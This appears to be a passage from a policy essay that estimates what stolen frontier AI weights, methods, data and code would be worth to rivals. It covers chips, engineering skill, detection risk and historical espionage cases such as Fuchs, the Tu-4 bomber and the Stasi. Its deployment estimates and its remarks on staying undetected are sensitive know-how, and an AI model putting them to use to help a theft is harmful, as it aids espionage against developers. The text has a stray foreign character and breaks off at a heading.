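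Other evidence seems at first to point the opposite way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training computation. Differences between companies mattered more among smaller models, where some developers got the same results with up to 61 times less computation than others.

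Gundlach and colleagues follow one change of method as training runs get larger, while Mertens and colleagues compare companies. In the companies' data, the computation used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any company's advantage in methods. A rival therefore can't reach the frontier with stolen methods alone, but one that wants a cheap, fairly good model might save a great deal by using them.

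The thief would still have to pick the right methods. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release dates, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their computation as the least efficient tenth. Some of that gap probably reflects tuning for particular tasks, which can raise or lower a model's score on this test without any secret method.

### Secrets measured in kilobytes

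For the AI 2027 scenario, Dean defined a company's valuable secrets as the most useful 10 kilobytes of text, about 1,700 words, from everything it learned in the past month. The company counts as secure against a given class of attacker if there is a 95% chance that no more than one of those kilobytes leaks.

A damaging leak can be very small. Amodei's few lines of code would fit easily into one kilobyte, while Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up two terabytes. Dean describes the difference as about a million-fold, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte.

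The definition ranks secrets but doesn't assign them values, so it can't be used to price a theft. The best kilobyte might be worth $100 million and the next one $1 million, or the two might be worth about the same. Losing 10% of the text could therefore mean losing almost all of the value or almost none.

The ranking also covers only the past month. A rival six months behind may gain more from an old secret it still lacks than from a new one it can't use yet. And plain text leaves out much of the skill needed to turn a method into a working system. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, considers that skill more useful to steal than blueprints.

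### Training data and environments

Data can be valued by the money and time the rival would have needed to get something equally good. Raw web text is worth very little by this measure. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Specially made data is much more expensive. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a practice task with software that runs it and scores the model's attempts. For example, the model might have to fix a broken program so that it passes a set of tests.

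Suppose a stolen collection of training data has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.51, the average yearly gain from better text in Patel and Han's experiments. For the $1 billion rival, that is worth $510 million a year if it has no other way to get such data. Now suppose it could commission an equally good collection for $20 million and receive it in four months. Training on worse data until then would cost it a third of $510 million, or $170 million. The theft then saves it $190 million in total, so valuing the data at the supplier's price alone would miss most of the gain.

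Stolen environments are useful only if their tasks are at about the right level for the rival's model. A model learns almost nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. The owner's easy environments may soon be too easy for the rival's model, and the hardest ones may be too hard. The rival still has to do the reinforcement learning itself, so stolen environments save it the cost of building them but not the cost of computing.

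The most valuable data might be records of people doing their jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the argument that AI will need millions of step-by-step records of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. If so, stealing a finished collection could save a rival years. Forethought doubts that collecting data would be such a strong barrier, so an estimate that the theft would save years would need good evidence that the rival had no quicker substitute.

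### Code

The size of a leaked program can be a poor guide to its value to a rival. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and writes 10,000 finished lines a year, rewriting the code would take 50 engineer-years and cost $15 million. If AI tools make the engineer ten times as fast, it would cost $1.5 million. A competitor that already had a good programming tool would not have rewritten the code, so the leak would save it none of that money.

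A competitor might still learn something from the leaked code. According to Lohn, it included a routine that Anthropic used to poison models trained to copy its product. A competitor that was copying Claude would very much like to know about that routine, but none would pay to rebuild it, so an estimate based on rebuilding cost leaves out this kind of value.

Training software can be worth far more than it would cost to rewrite. Suppose stolen code lets a rival raise its chips' utilisation from 15% to 23%, the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Each chip-hour would then do 1.53 times as much work. For a rival that spends $1 billion a year on training, the extra work would be worth about $530 million a year. A compute-equivalent gain calculated in FLOP would show no improvement, because the model needs as many operations as before. The rival would also need similar chips, since software optimised for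 one kind may run badly on another.

### When weights and methods are worth more together

For a rival that only wants to match the owner's current model, stolen weights and stolen methods are partial substitutes. Suppose the owner spent $500 million on the final training run, and the rival's methods are six months behind. The rival would need 1.73 times as much computing to match the model, which would cost $866 million. Stealing the weights saves all of that. Stealing only the methods cuts the cost to $500 million, a saving of $366 million. Stealing both saves $866 million on this model, the same as stealing the weights alone. Adding the two separate savings would give $1.23 billion, which is more than the rival would have spent on the model.

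When a rival wants to build something better, stolen weights and techniques can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Davidson and colleagues note that post-training techniques often work only on models that are large enough, so a rival with a weak model may get little from the owner's techniques until it also has the owner's weights.

Suppose the rival could earn $400 million from an improved version of the stolen model, and that producing it would take the owner's methods and $50 million of extra post-training. If the rival stole only the weights, it wouldn't know how to make the improvements. If it stole only the methods, it would first have to spend $500 million training a base model, and would lose $150 million on the project. If it stole both, it would gain $350 million that neither theft alone would have given it.

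The owner's software for running the model can also make stolen weights more valuable. If it cuts the time to deploy them from two months to one, a rival that is 6.9 months behind gains 5.9 months from the weights instead of 4.9. Without the weights, a rival whose own models have a different design might have no use for the software.

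## Does the rival have the chips and skills to use stolen weights?

A stolen model is worth nothing to a thief that can't run it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) examines a similar problem in companies, some of which profit much more than others from outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it partly as a by-product of their own research. They cite an experiment in which students who knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

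For stolen weights, absorptive capacity includes hardware as well as knowledge. The thief needs enough memory to hold the model, enough chips to run it at the scale it wants, software that works with both the model and the chips, and engineers to put these together. It also needs a use for which the stolen model is better than its alternatives. Companies that meet all these conditions would usually have built something similar soon anyway, so they often need the stolen model least.

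### Fitting the model into memory

Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. A model with five trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte, would take up 5 terabytes, or 5,000 gigabytes. Nvidia lists its H200 chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 36 chips (5,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 35.5).

Servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice the thief needs five servers, or 40 chips. That leaves 640 gigabytes of working memory, which mostly holds the model's intermediate results for the text it is handling. Longer documents and more simultaneous users require more of this memory. The slightly older H100 had a transaction price of $2.74 per chip per hour in October 2026. At that price, 40 chips cost about $110 an hour, or $960,000 a year.

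Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut the minimum to 18 chips, usually with some loss of quality. A thief using Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each would need 79.

A thief can't save memory by loading only the weights that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but different requests use different weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) shows that a system handling many requests at once may have to load nearly all of them. It also shows that such models need many users before each answer becomes cheap, so a thief with few users pays more per answer than the owner.

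### From one copy to many users

DeepSeek's own service has used about 100 times the minimum number of chips needed to hold its models in memory. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models occupied an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips in total, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could have held one copy of each model.

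Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the system generated 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each answer. That works out to an average of about 93,000 answers in progress at once, or 51 per chip.

A five-trillion-weight model would do more arithmetic per token than V3. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. If the stolen model used the same proportion, it would use 186 billion, five times as many as V3. If each chip then handles a fifth as many answers, it can support about ten AI agents at once.

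| Agents working at once | Chips needed | Yearly rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $24 million |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $240 million |
| 1 million | 100,000 | $2.4 billion |

An agent that writes 21 tokens per second without stopping produces 1.8 million tokens a day. The smallest system in the table could therefore complete about 700 tasks a day if each took a million tokens. Newer chips would raise these rough figures, and agents that read very long files would lower them.

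### When running costs outweigh the theft

To show how running costs lower the value of stolen weights, Ord imagines that training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computation per answer grows 100-fold. The thief then saves only the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run, which he says falls about fourfold a year, and still has to pay for the extra computation every time it uses the model.

Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computation per answer helps about as much as using five times as much in pretraining. Using 100 times as much per answer would therefore be like making the training run 25 times as large. But the thief's chips could then do only a hundredth as many tasks, so 40 chips that once supported 400 agents would support four.

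His premise of a plateau in training has not held up. By July 2026 the most expensive known training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, so weights had become more expensive to replace. His point about running costs still applies, but how much it matters depends on what the thief wants to do.

For mass commercial use, running costs can easily exceed training costs. Serving a million agents for a year costs $2.4 billion in the example above, nearly five times the $500 million for Grok 4's final run. But if the rival would otherwise have served the same customers with an equally good model of its own, it would have paid the $2.4 billion anyway, so the theft still saves it $500 million. Running costs reduce the gain only if they are higher with the stolen model. If the rival's chips run the stolen model less efficiently, raising the cost by 20%, the extra $480 million a year would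 cancel the training saving in about a year.

Ord's argument is much weaker for a few high-value operations. An intelligence service could run 400 agents for about $1 million a year. At that price, a million tokens cost about $3.60, so a task that usually takes a million tokens would cost $3,600 with 1,000 times as much computation. Ord points out that users can concentrate computation on a few important tasks, although current methods eventually stop benefiting from more of it.

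How the owner used the extra computation matters to a thief who wants to train the model further. An owner can use long, computation-heavy attempts at a problem to produce training examples for a model that then solves similar problems with less computation. In Ord's example, DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero search through thousands of possible moves in the board game Go, then trained a new version to predict the results of that search. Training this way stores some of the computation's benefit in the weights, so a thief gets that benefit without repeating the computation.

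Further training also requires many more chips at minimum. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, including extra copies and records of recent adjustments. A model with five trillion weights would need 80 terabytes, the memory of 568 H200s. A thief with 40 chips could use methods that need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but it couldn't retrain the whole model this way.

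### Software and engineers

Toner says a thief gets a model's capabilities without needing the world-class team that created it. The thief still needs a team that can run the model, and how long that takes depends heavily on the chips.

DeepSeek's release of its V4 models in April 2026 was a good test of what it takes to run a new model's weights. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured how well the largest version ran on different hardware in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. On Nvidia chips, two widely used free programs could run the model immediately. On AMD's MI355X chip, it初 produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, but AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days.

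The work across all the hardware took thousands of engineering hours. For example, 4,000 hours is ten weeks of work for ten engineers. A thief needs to get the model running on only one kind of chip, but it can't rely on the chip maker or a large community of volunteers to help with a model it isn't supposed to have.

Mistakes can also be hard to spot. Nvidia's program for running models assumed one dimension of the network was 4,096, but V4 Pro's was 7,168. A safety check caught the mismatch, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the problem. The program then ran without crashing and produced invalid text. Outsiders found the error after about a week and wrote the fix. A small secret team working with stolen weights might have spent much longer wondering whether the file was damaged.

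Getting a model to run cheaply takes longer than getting it to run at all. In early May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek described its serving system, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reported that free software running on 96 H100s nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput. LMSYS believed no earlier free software had done this at large scale. Two months is therefore a reasonable assumption for getting a stolen model to run cheaply. A thief with the owner's code and the right chips might need only days, and one with neither could easily need several months.

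### How many chips China has

Chinese rivals are the best-documented potential users of stolen weights. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that they had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This unit compares chips by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

| How China gets the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
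|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently, estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their known work and also got about 2.8 million. That analyst admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is only mildly reassuring.

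Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total higher, at 660,000 through the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It combined two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations, discounted the unproven allegations, and scaled up the rest for undetected smuggling. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. Using the combined figure would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3.05 million.

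Adding newer reports of smuggling to Epoch AI's estimate could count some chips twice. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes a network centred on a businesswoman, and *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) identifies her as the head of the cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI had already allowed for chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

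Rented chips are poorly suited to running a stolen model, because the thief would have to copy the weights into somebody else's data centre. They are also becoming harder to rent. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was investigating how Chinese companies legally rent chips abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes companies trying to reserve capacity before new restrictions. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the United States issued a rule in November to close this route. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 2.0 million with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

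However, these totals may understate a rival's capacity to run stolen weights, because they measure arithmetic speed, and producing text often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running models. ChinaTalk's count treats about 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add nearly 1.3 million to the total.

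Huawei's chips are also better suited to running a model than to training one. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 is worth three to five Huawei chips for running models, but eight to ten for training at the frontier. By those ratios, 16,000 Huawei chips could replace about 4,000 GB300s for running a stolen model, but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training a new one. Stealing a model would therefore let a Chinese rival skip training, the work its domestic chips do worst. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

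The United States has much more computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost as many as ChinaTalk counted inside China. American policy could narrow the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. Measured in H100-equivalents, those chips would more than double China's total.

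### Which thieves could run a stolen model

Leading Chinese companies have the engineers to run a stolen model, which requires less talent than inventing a better one. Moonshot built Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, more than half as many as the hypothetical stolen model. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* analysed 223 authors of DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Epoch AI thinks American laboratories probably still have the best researchers, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

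Rivals' chips are often busy. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript. Cunningham estimates that these chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, counting both input and output, and that demand for DeepSeek's models is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek could replace V4 Pro with a stolen model, but a model three times as large would probably serve fewer customers on the same chips. Each chip running the stolen model would then cost DeepSeek the scarcity price, which is the value of the work the stolen model displaced.

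The Chinese state could draw on many companies' chips. It has also been building its own computing network, which had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips had probably reached Chinese universities too. An intelligence service wouldn't need a large share of these chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, in theory enough to run about 800,000 agents. That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

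Other states vary far more in their chips and skills. Since 2022, about 18% of the world's AI computing has gone to countries other than the United States and China, so most governments have little of it. A state with 2,000 suitable chips could still run about 20,000 AI agents, which would be plenty for spying. Its harder problem may be finding engineers who have worked with such large models, especially if it has no domestic AI company.

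Smaller companies can often rent enough chips to use stolen weights. MiniMax's research spending in the first three quarters of 2025 was enough to rent about 11,000 chips continuously over that period, at $2 per chip per hour, and even a start-up could afford to rent 40. Companies that already host open-weight models have much of the necessary knowledge, so detection and lawsuits would probably be greater obstacles than engineering.

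A successful criminal group could also pay $1 million a year for chips, but it would need to find a provider that asks few questions and hire engineers it could trust. If a free model could write the group's fraudulent messages almost as well as the stolen one, the group would have no good reason to do this work.

### Using the model without being caught

If a company sells access to a stolen model, the owner may recognise it. Published weights can also contain clues about how a developer made them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted chips in Chinese models. A cautious thief might therefore use the stolen model only internally, giving up most of its commercial value.

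Both staff and companies face legal risk. Toner notes that in January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the American Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential information from Google. Companies with foreign customers could also face lawsuits or lose access to suppliers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread abroad. A developer that openly offered a stolen model would risk losing access to them.

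An intelligence service has little to fear from a foreign court, but it may want to steal again, and an owner who discovers the theft can close the route the thief used. The service therefore has a reason to keep the model on isolated machines and tell very few people about it, which leaves fewer engineers to get it working. Smuggled chips make that work harder, because Nvidia wouldn't repair a large cluster of them.

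The service could get help by giving the weights to a leading AI company, but then more people would know. Companies can be bad at keeping secrets. The DeepSeek transcript, for example, came from a discussion with investors that its founder had intended to be private.

Handing over the weights also takes time, as it did with stolen secrets in earlier industrial espionage. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", specialists who collect outside information and translate it for colleagues, but argue that even a good gatekeeper isn't enough if those colleagues lack relevant knowledge. Hackers who don't understand AI might copy an old version of the model or leave behind the code needed to run it. By the time an engineer noticed, the hackers might have lost access to the owner's network.

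Suppose approval takes a month, moving the weights to a suitable company takes another, and getting them to run efficiently takes two. If the rival is 6.9 months behind, the theft then shortens its lag by only 2.9 months, even if the engineers do everything well.

### A usable fraction and a delay

Absorptive capacity affects both how much of the stolen model's potential a thief can use and when it can start. An estimate can express these as a usable fraction and a delay:

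*equivalent months of full use = usable fraction × (lag − months to deploy)*

The usable fraction is the number of suitable chips the thief can spare divided by the number it needs for its purpose, capped at 100%. The fraction is zero if the thief can't hold one copy of the model. The gain is also zero if deployment takes longer than the lag.

The next table applies this to the five-trillion-weight model. The chip numbers and delays are assumptions. For the small state and the criminal group, the lag is the six months until an equally good open-weight model appears.

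| Thief | Purpose | Chips needed | Chips available | Usable fraction | Lag | Delay | Equivalent months of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company | 100,000 commercial agents | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 6.9 months | 2 months | 2.0 |
| Chinese intelligence service | 10,000 agents for spying | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 6.9 months | 4 months | 2.9 |
| Small state | 100,000 agents for public services | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 6 months | 3 months | 0.6 |
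| Criminal group | 240 agents for fraud | 36 | 24 | 0% | 6 months | 2 months | 0 |

A month of spying and a month of customer service may be worth very different amounts, so the months in the last column aren't directly comparable. The fraction is also accurate only if each extra chip adds about the same value. If the company serves its most profitable customers first, 40% of the chips might bring in well over 40% of the profit.

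Combining the fraction and the delay into one discount gives wrong answers when the lag changes. The Chinese company gets 2.0 of a possible 6.9 months, or 28%. If its lag were only two months, a 28% discount factor would still give it more than half a month of full use, when it would actually gain nothing. If the lag were 12 months, the same factor would give 3.4 months instead of the correct 4.0.

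A single discount is even more misleading near a threshold. The criminal group can't run the model because it has only two thirds of the chips it needs. If it compressed each weight to half a byte, it would need only 18 chips to hold the model and could use it. If an analyst thinks the compression has a 50% chance of working, it's better to report that chance and both outcomes than to describe the model as 50% usable.

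## How much time did earlier espionage save?

An analyst valuing a theft has to guess how long the thief will take to put the stolen asset to use and how long the thief would have taken to develop an equivalent without it. Historians and economists have studied both questions for a few older thefts, partly from the thief's own records.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb as part of a British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed on a sketch and notes in mid-1945, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. The design was for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In an interview published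 by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the historian Richard Rhodes called it a "carbon copy" of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, believes espionage saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Others give narrower ranges. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

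An American official had some reason to exaggerate the damage and a Soviet physicist had some reason to play down the help, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. But neither could know what would have happened without Fuchs.

American forecasts are a poor substitute for that knowledge. In October 1946, US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a history published by the CIA. If the Soviets would have built the bomb in those years without spies, espionage saved them between four months and more than four years. But the forecasters had very little evidence, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that other American predictions ranged from two years to never. The 1949 Soviet test surprised Americans partly because they had underrated Soviet industry.

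The stolen information was most useful for choosing what to work on. Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, wrote that it let his team skip many laborious phases of research. Soviet scientists later acknowledged that it had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said they still had to solve many problems themselves. Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief who oversaw the project, suspected the reports might be disinformation, so the physicists had to check them.

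Stolen documents could not supply the uranium that the Soviet bomb project needed. The Soviet Union got it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and later from deposits in Central Asia that prisoners mined, according to The New York Review of Books. Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, told an interviewer that finding a cache of uranium oxide through Germany had saved the project about a year. His account, held by the National Security Archive, is second-hand, but it suggests that this find saved the project about as much time as its most famous spy did.

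Kurchatov's team had planned to finish in two and a half years. According to Weapons and Warfare, problems with the reactor that made the plutonium added eighteen months, so the work took four years from Stalin's order in August 1945.

A delay like that limits how much time a stolen design can save. Suppose a country needs four years to make enough plutonium, and would need five years to design a bomb on its own or three with stolen plans. If it does both jobs at once, the plans cut two years from the design work but bring the bomb forward by only one year, from year five to year four, because the country still has to wait for the plutonium. If it could design the bomb on its own in four years, the plans would save no time.

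### Copying a complete bomber

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about a weapon, but it had physical examples of the B-29, then the most advanced American bomber. Three landed almost intact in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after missions against Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane. Engineers took one apart and measured it, flew another and kept the third for reference.

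The Soviet engineers still had to re-engineer much of the plane. Boeing had specified the thickness of the aluminium skin in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled sheets in metric sizes. Rounding up everywhere would have made the plane too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure piece by piece. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns, and suppliers had to learn to make new materials and instruments.

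The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. It took two years to go from order to first flight, about as long as Boeing had taken with the original. Copying may still have saved time, because Soviet industry started from further behind and Tupolev's own four-engined bomber might have taken much longer. If that bomber had needed four years to reach its first flight, the captured planes would have saved two, but the four-year figure is only an assumption.

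The work also left Soviet factories better at building large aircraft. A thief can run stolen weights without learning anything comparable.

### East Germany's twenty years of industrial espionage

Both projects had priority for Soviet resources. East Germany stole technology that was much more ordinary, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much the East German economy gained from it.

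The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the technical material its informants sent from the West. It lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. In a 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to sort the items into 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics.

For each industry, the researchers compared the number of stolen items received over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They controlled for patenting, the existing productivity gap, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected every industry at once. An increase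 of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, was associated with a fall of about 7% in the ratio of Western to Eastern productivity.

In the published version, they estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 paper put West German productivity in 1989 at 2.9 times East Germany's, which means East Germany reached 35% of the Western level and would have reached 30% without espionage. The working paper's estimate of the effect was only about 6%, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the method.

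The 13.3% shortfall is hard to convert into years. East German productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average across the industries, and at that pace it would take about nine years to make up the shortfall. But the 1.5% already includes the help from espionage, and growth without it would have been slower. The nine years also accumulated over two decades of continuous theft, so they aren't comparable to the head start from a single stolen design.

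In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, East Germany fell further behind the West despite its espionage. According to the working paper, Western productivity in this industry rose from 4.8 times the Eastern level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached 6.6 times without espionage. An analyst who looked only at the final gap would have called the espionage a failure, even though East Germany gained a lot compared with what it would have achieved alone.

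The stolen material varied widely in value. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of items "very valuable", and these seem to have produced most of the gain. But items rated low also appeared to help more than average ones, so either the ratings or the estimates are unreliable. Each item helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. The effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps was about six times as large as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps, and in the quarter with the largest gaps it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineers closer to the frontier could presumably make better use of what they received, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

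### What happened to domestic research

Espionage seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. In the working paper, an extra 1.4 stolen items per million euros of output was associated with 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros over the following three years, a drop equal to about half the East German average. Patents are a rough measure of research, though, and a factory copying a Western product would have had less to patent however much research it did.

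The simulations suggest that this displacement reduced the benefit of espionage but didn't cancel it. Without spying, the gap in 1989 would have been about 9% larger if East Germany had done no extra research of its own, and about 6% larger if it had done more research to compensate. In this case, roughly a third of the estimated gain disappears once the estimate accounts for the extra research a thief would otherwise have done.

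The historian Kristie Macrakis judges the programme more harshly, as a failure in the end, because secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs. One of her examples is the one-megabit memory chip. The head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and the deliveries she lists arrived between May and September 1988, at least eighteen months later. In that industry, a chip could become outdated in a few years. Meyersson himself called espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader", in remarks quoted by OODA Loop.

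### How strong is the causal claim?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. The comparison would overstate the effect of espionage if the Stasi sent more informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway. It would understate the effect if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, or if faster Western innovation left more to steal.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to get around this in two ways. First, they used only the flow of information predicted from where informants already worked in 1970, before priorities changed. Second, they looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. The first method gave an effect about a third larger than the main estimate, and the second gave one about two and a half times as large as the main estimate, though neither difference was statistically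 significant. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries that never received it, and overall it didn't.

These checks make it unlikely that the whole effect is a coincidence, but they leave its size uncertain. The study covers only 16 industries, and its productivity figures depend on converting a planned economy's output into market prices after the fact. The final simulation also sets espionage to zero, which did not happen in any year of the data.

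*The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, adds that East Germany faced a severe trade embargo and spied with older technology, but describes the lessons as relevant to centralised governments today.

### Why complex weapons became harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate because their growing complexity has outweighed the help from globalisation and electronic spying. So even if stolen knowledge sped up the Soviet bomb and helped East German industry, a modern state with far better hacking tools may not gain more from stealing weapons technology.

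Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite limited access to British technology. China started work on the J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. During that time, hackers took about 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China had also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. They still judged the J-20 inferior to the American F-22, which had also taken about twenty years to develop.

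One reason they give is that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each can interfere with others in ways the drawings don't show. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar.

Manufacturing can also require equipment that the thief doesn't have. The Soviet Union got information about quiet American submarine propellers from the Walker spy ring, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to make such propellers. The secrets became much more valuable after it bought suitable machines from companies in Japan and Norway, in breach of Western export rules.

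Their other argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have learned by doing and haven't written down, or can't. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used historical records and interviews with weapon designers to argue that designing a bomb requires judgement that passes from one designer to another. If a generation stopped designing and testing, they argued, later engineers would have to reinvent part of the craft even if they had the documents.

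British experience somewhat supports this. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet its first test came more than five years after it decided, in January 1947, to build a bomb. Having a much smaller budget than America probably explains some of the delay.

Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, is a cleaner example because the country trying to copy it had every legal right to the secret and had once known it. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s but then lost most of the staff who knew how, and it had kept few records of the process. Gilli and Gilli report that reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

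### The replies

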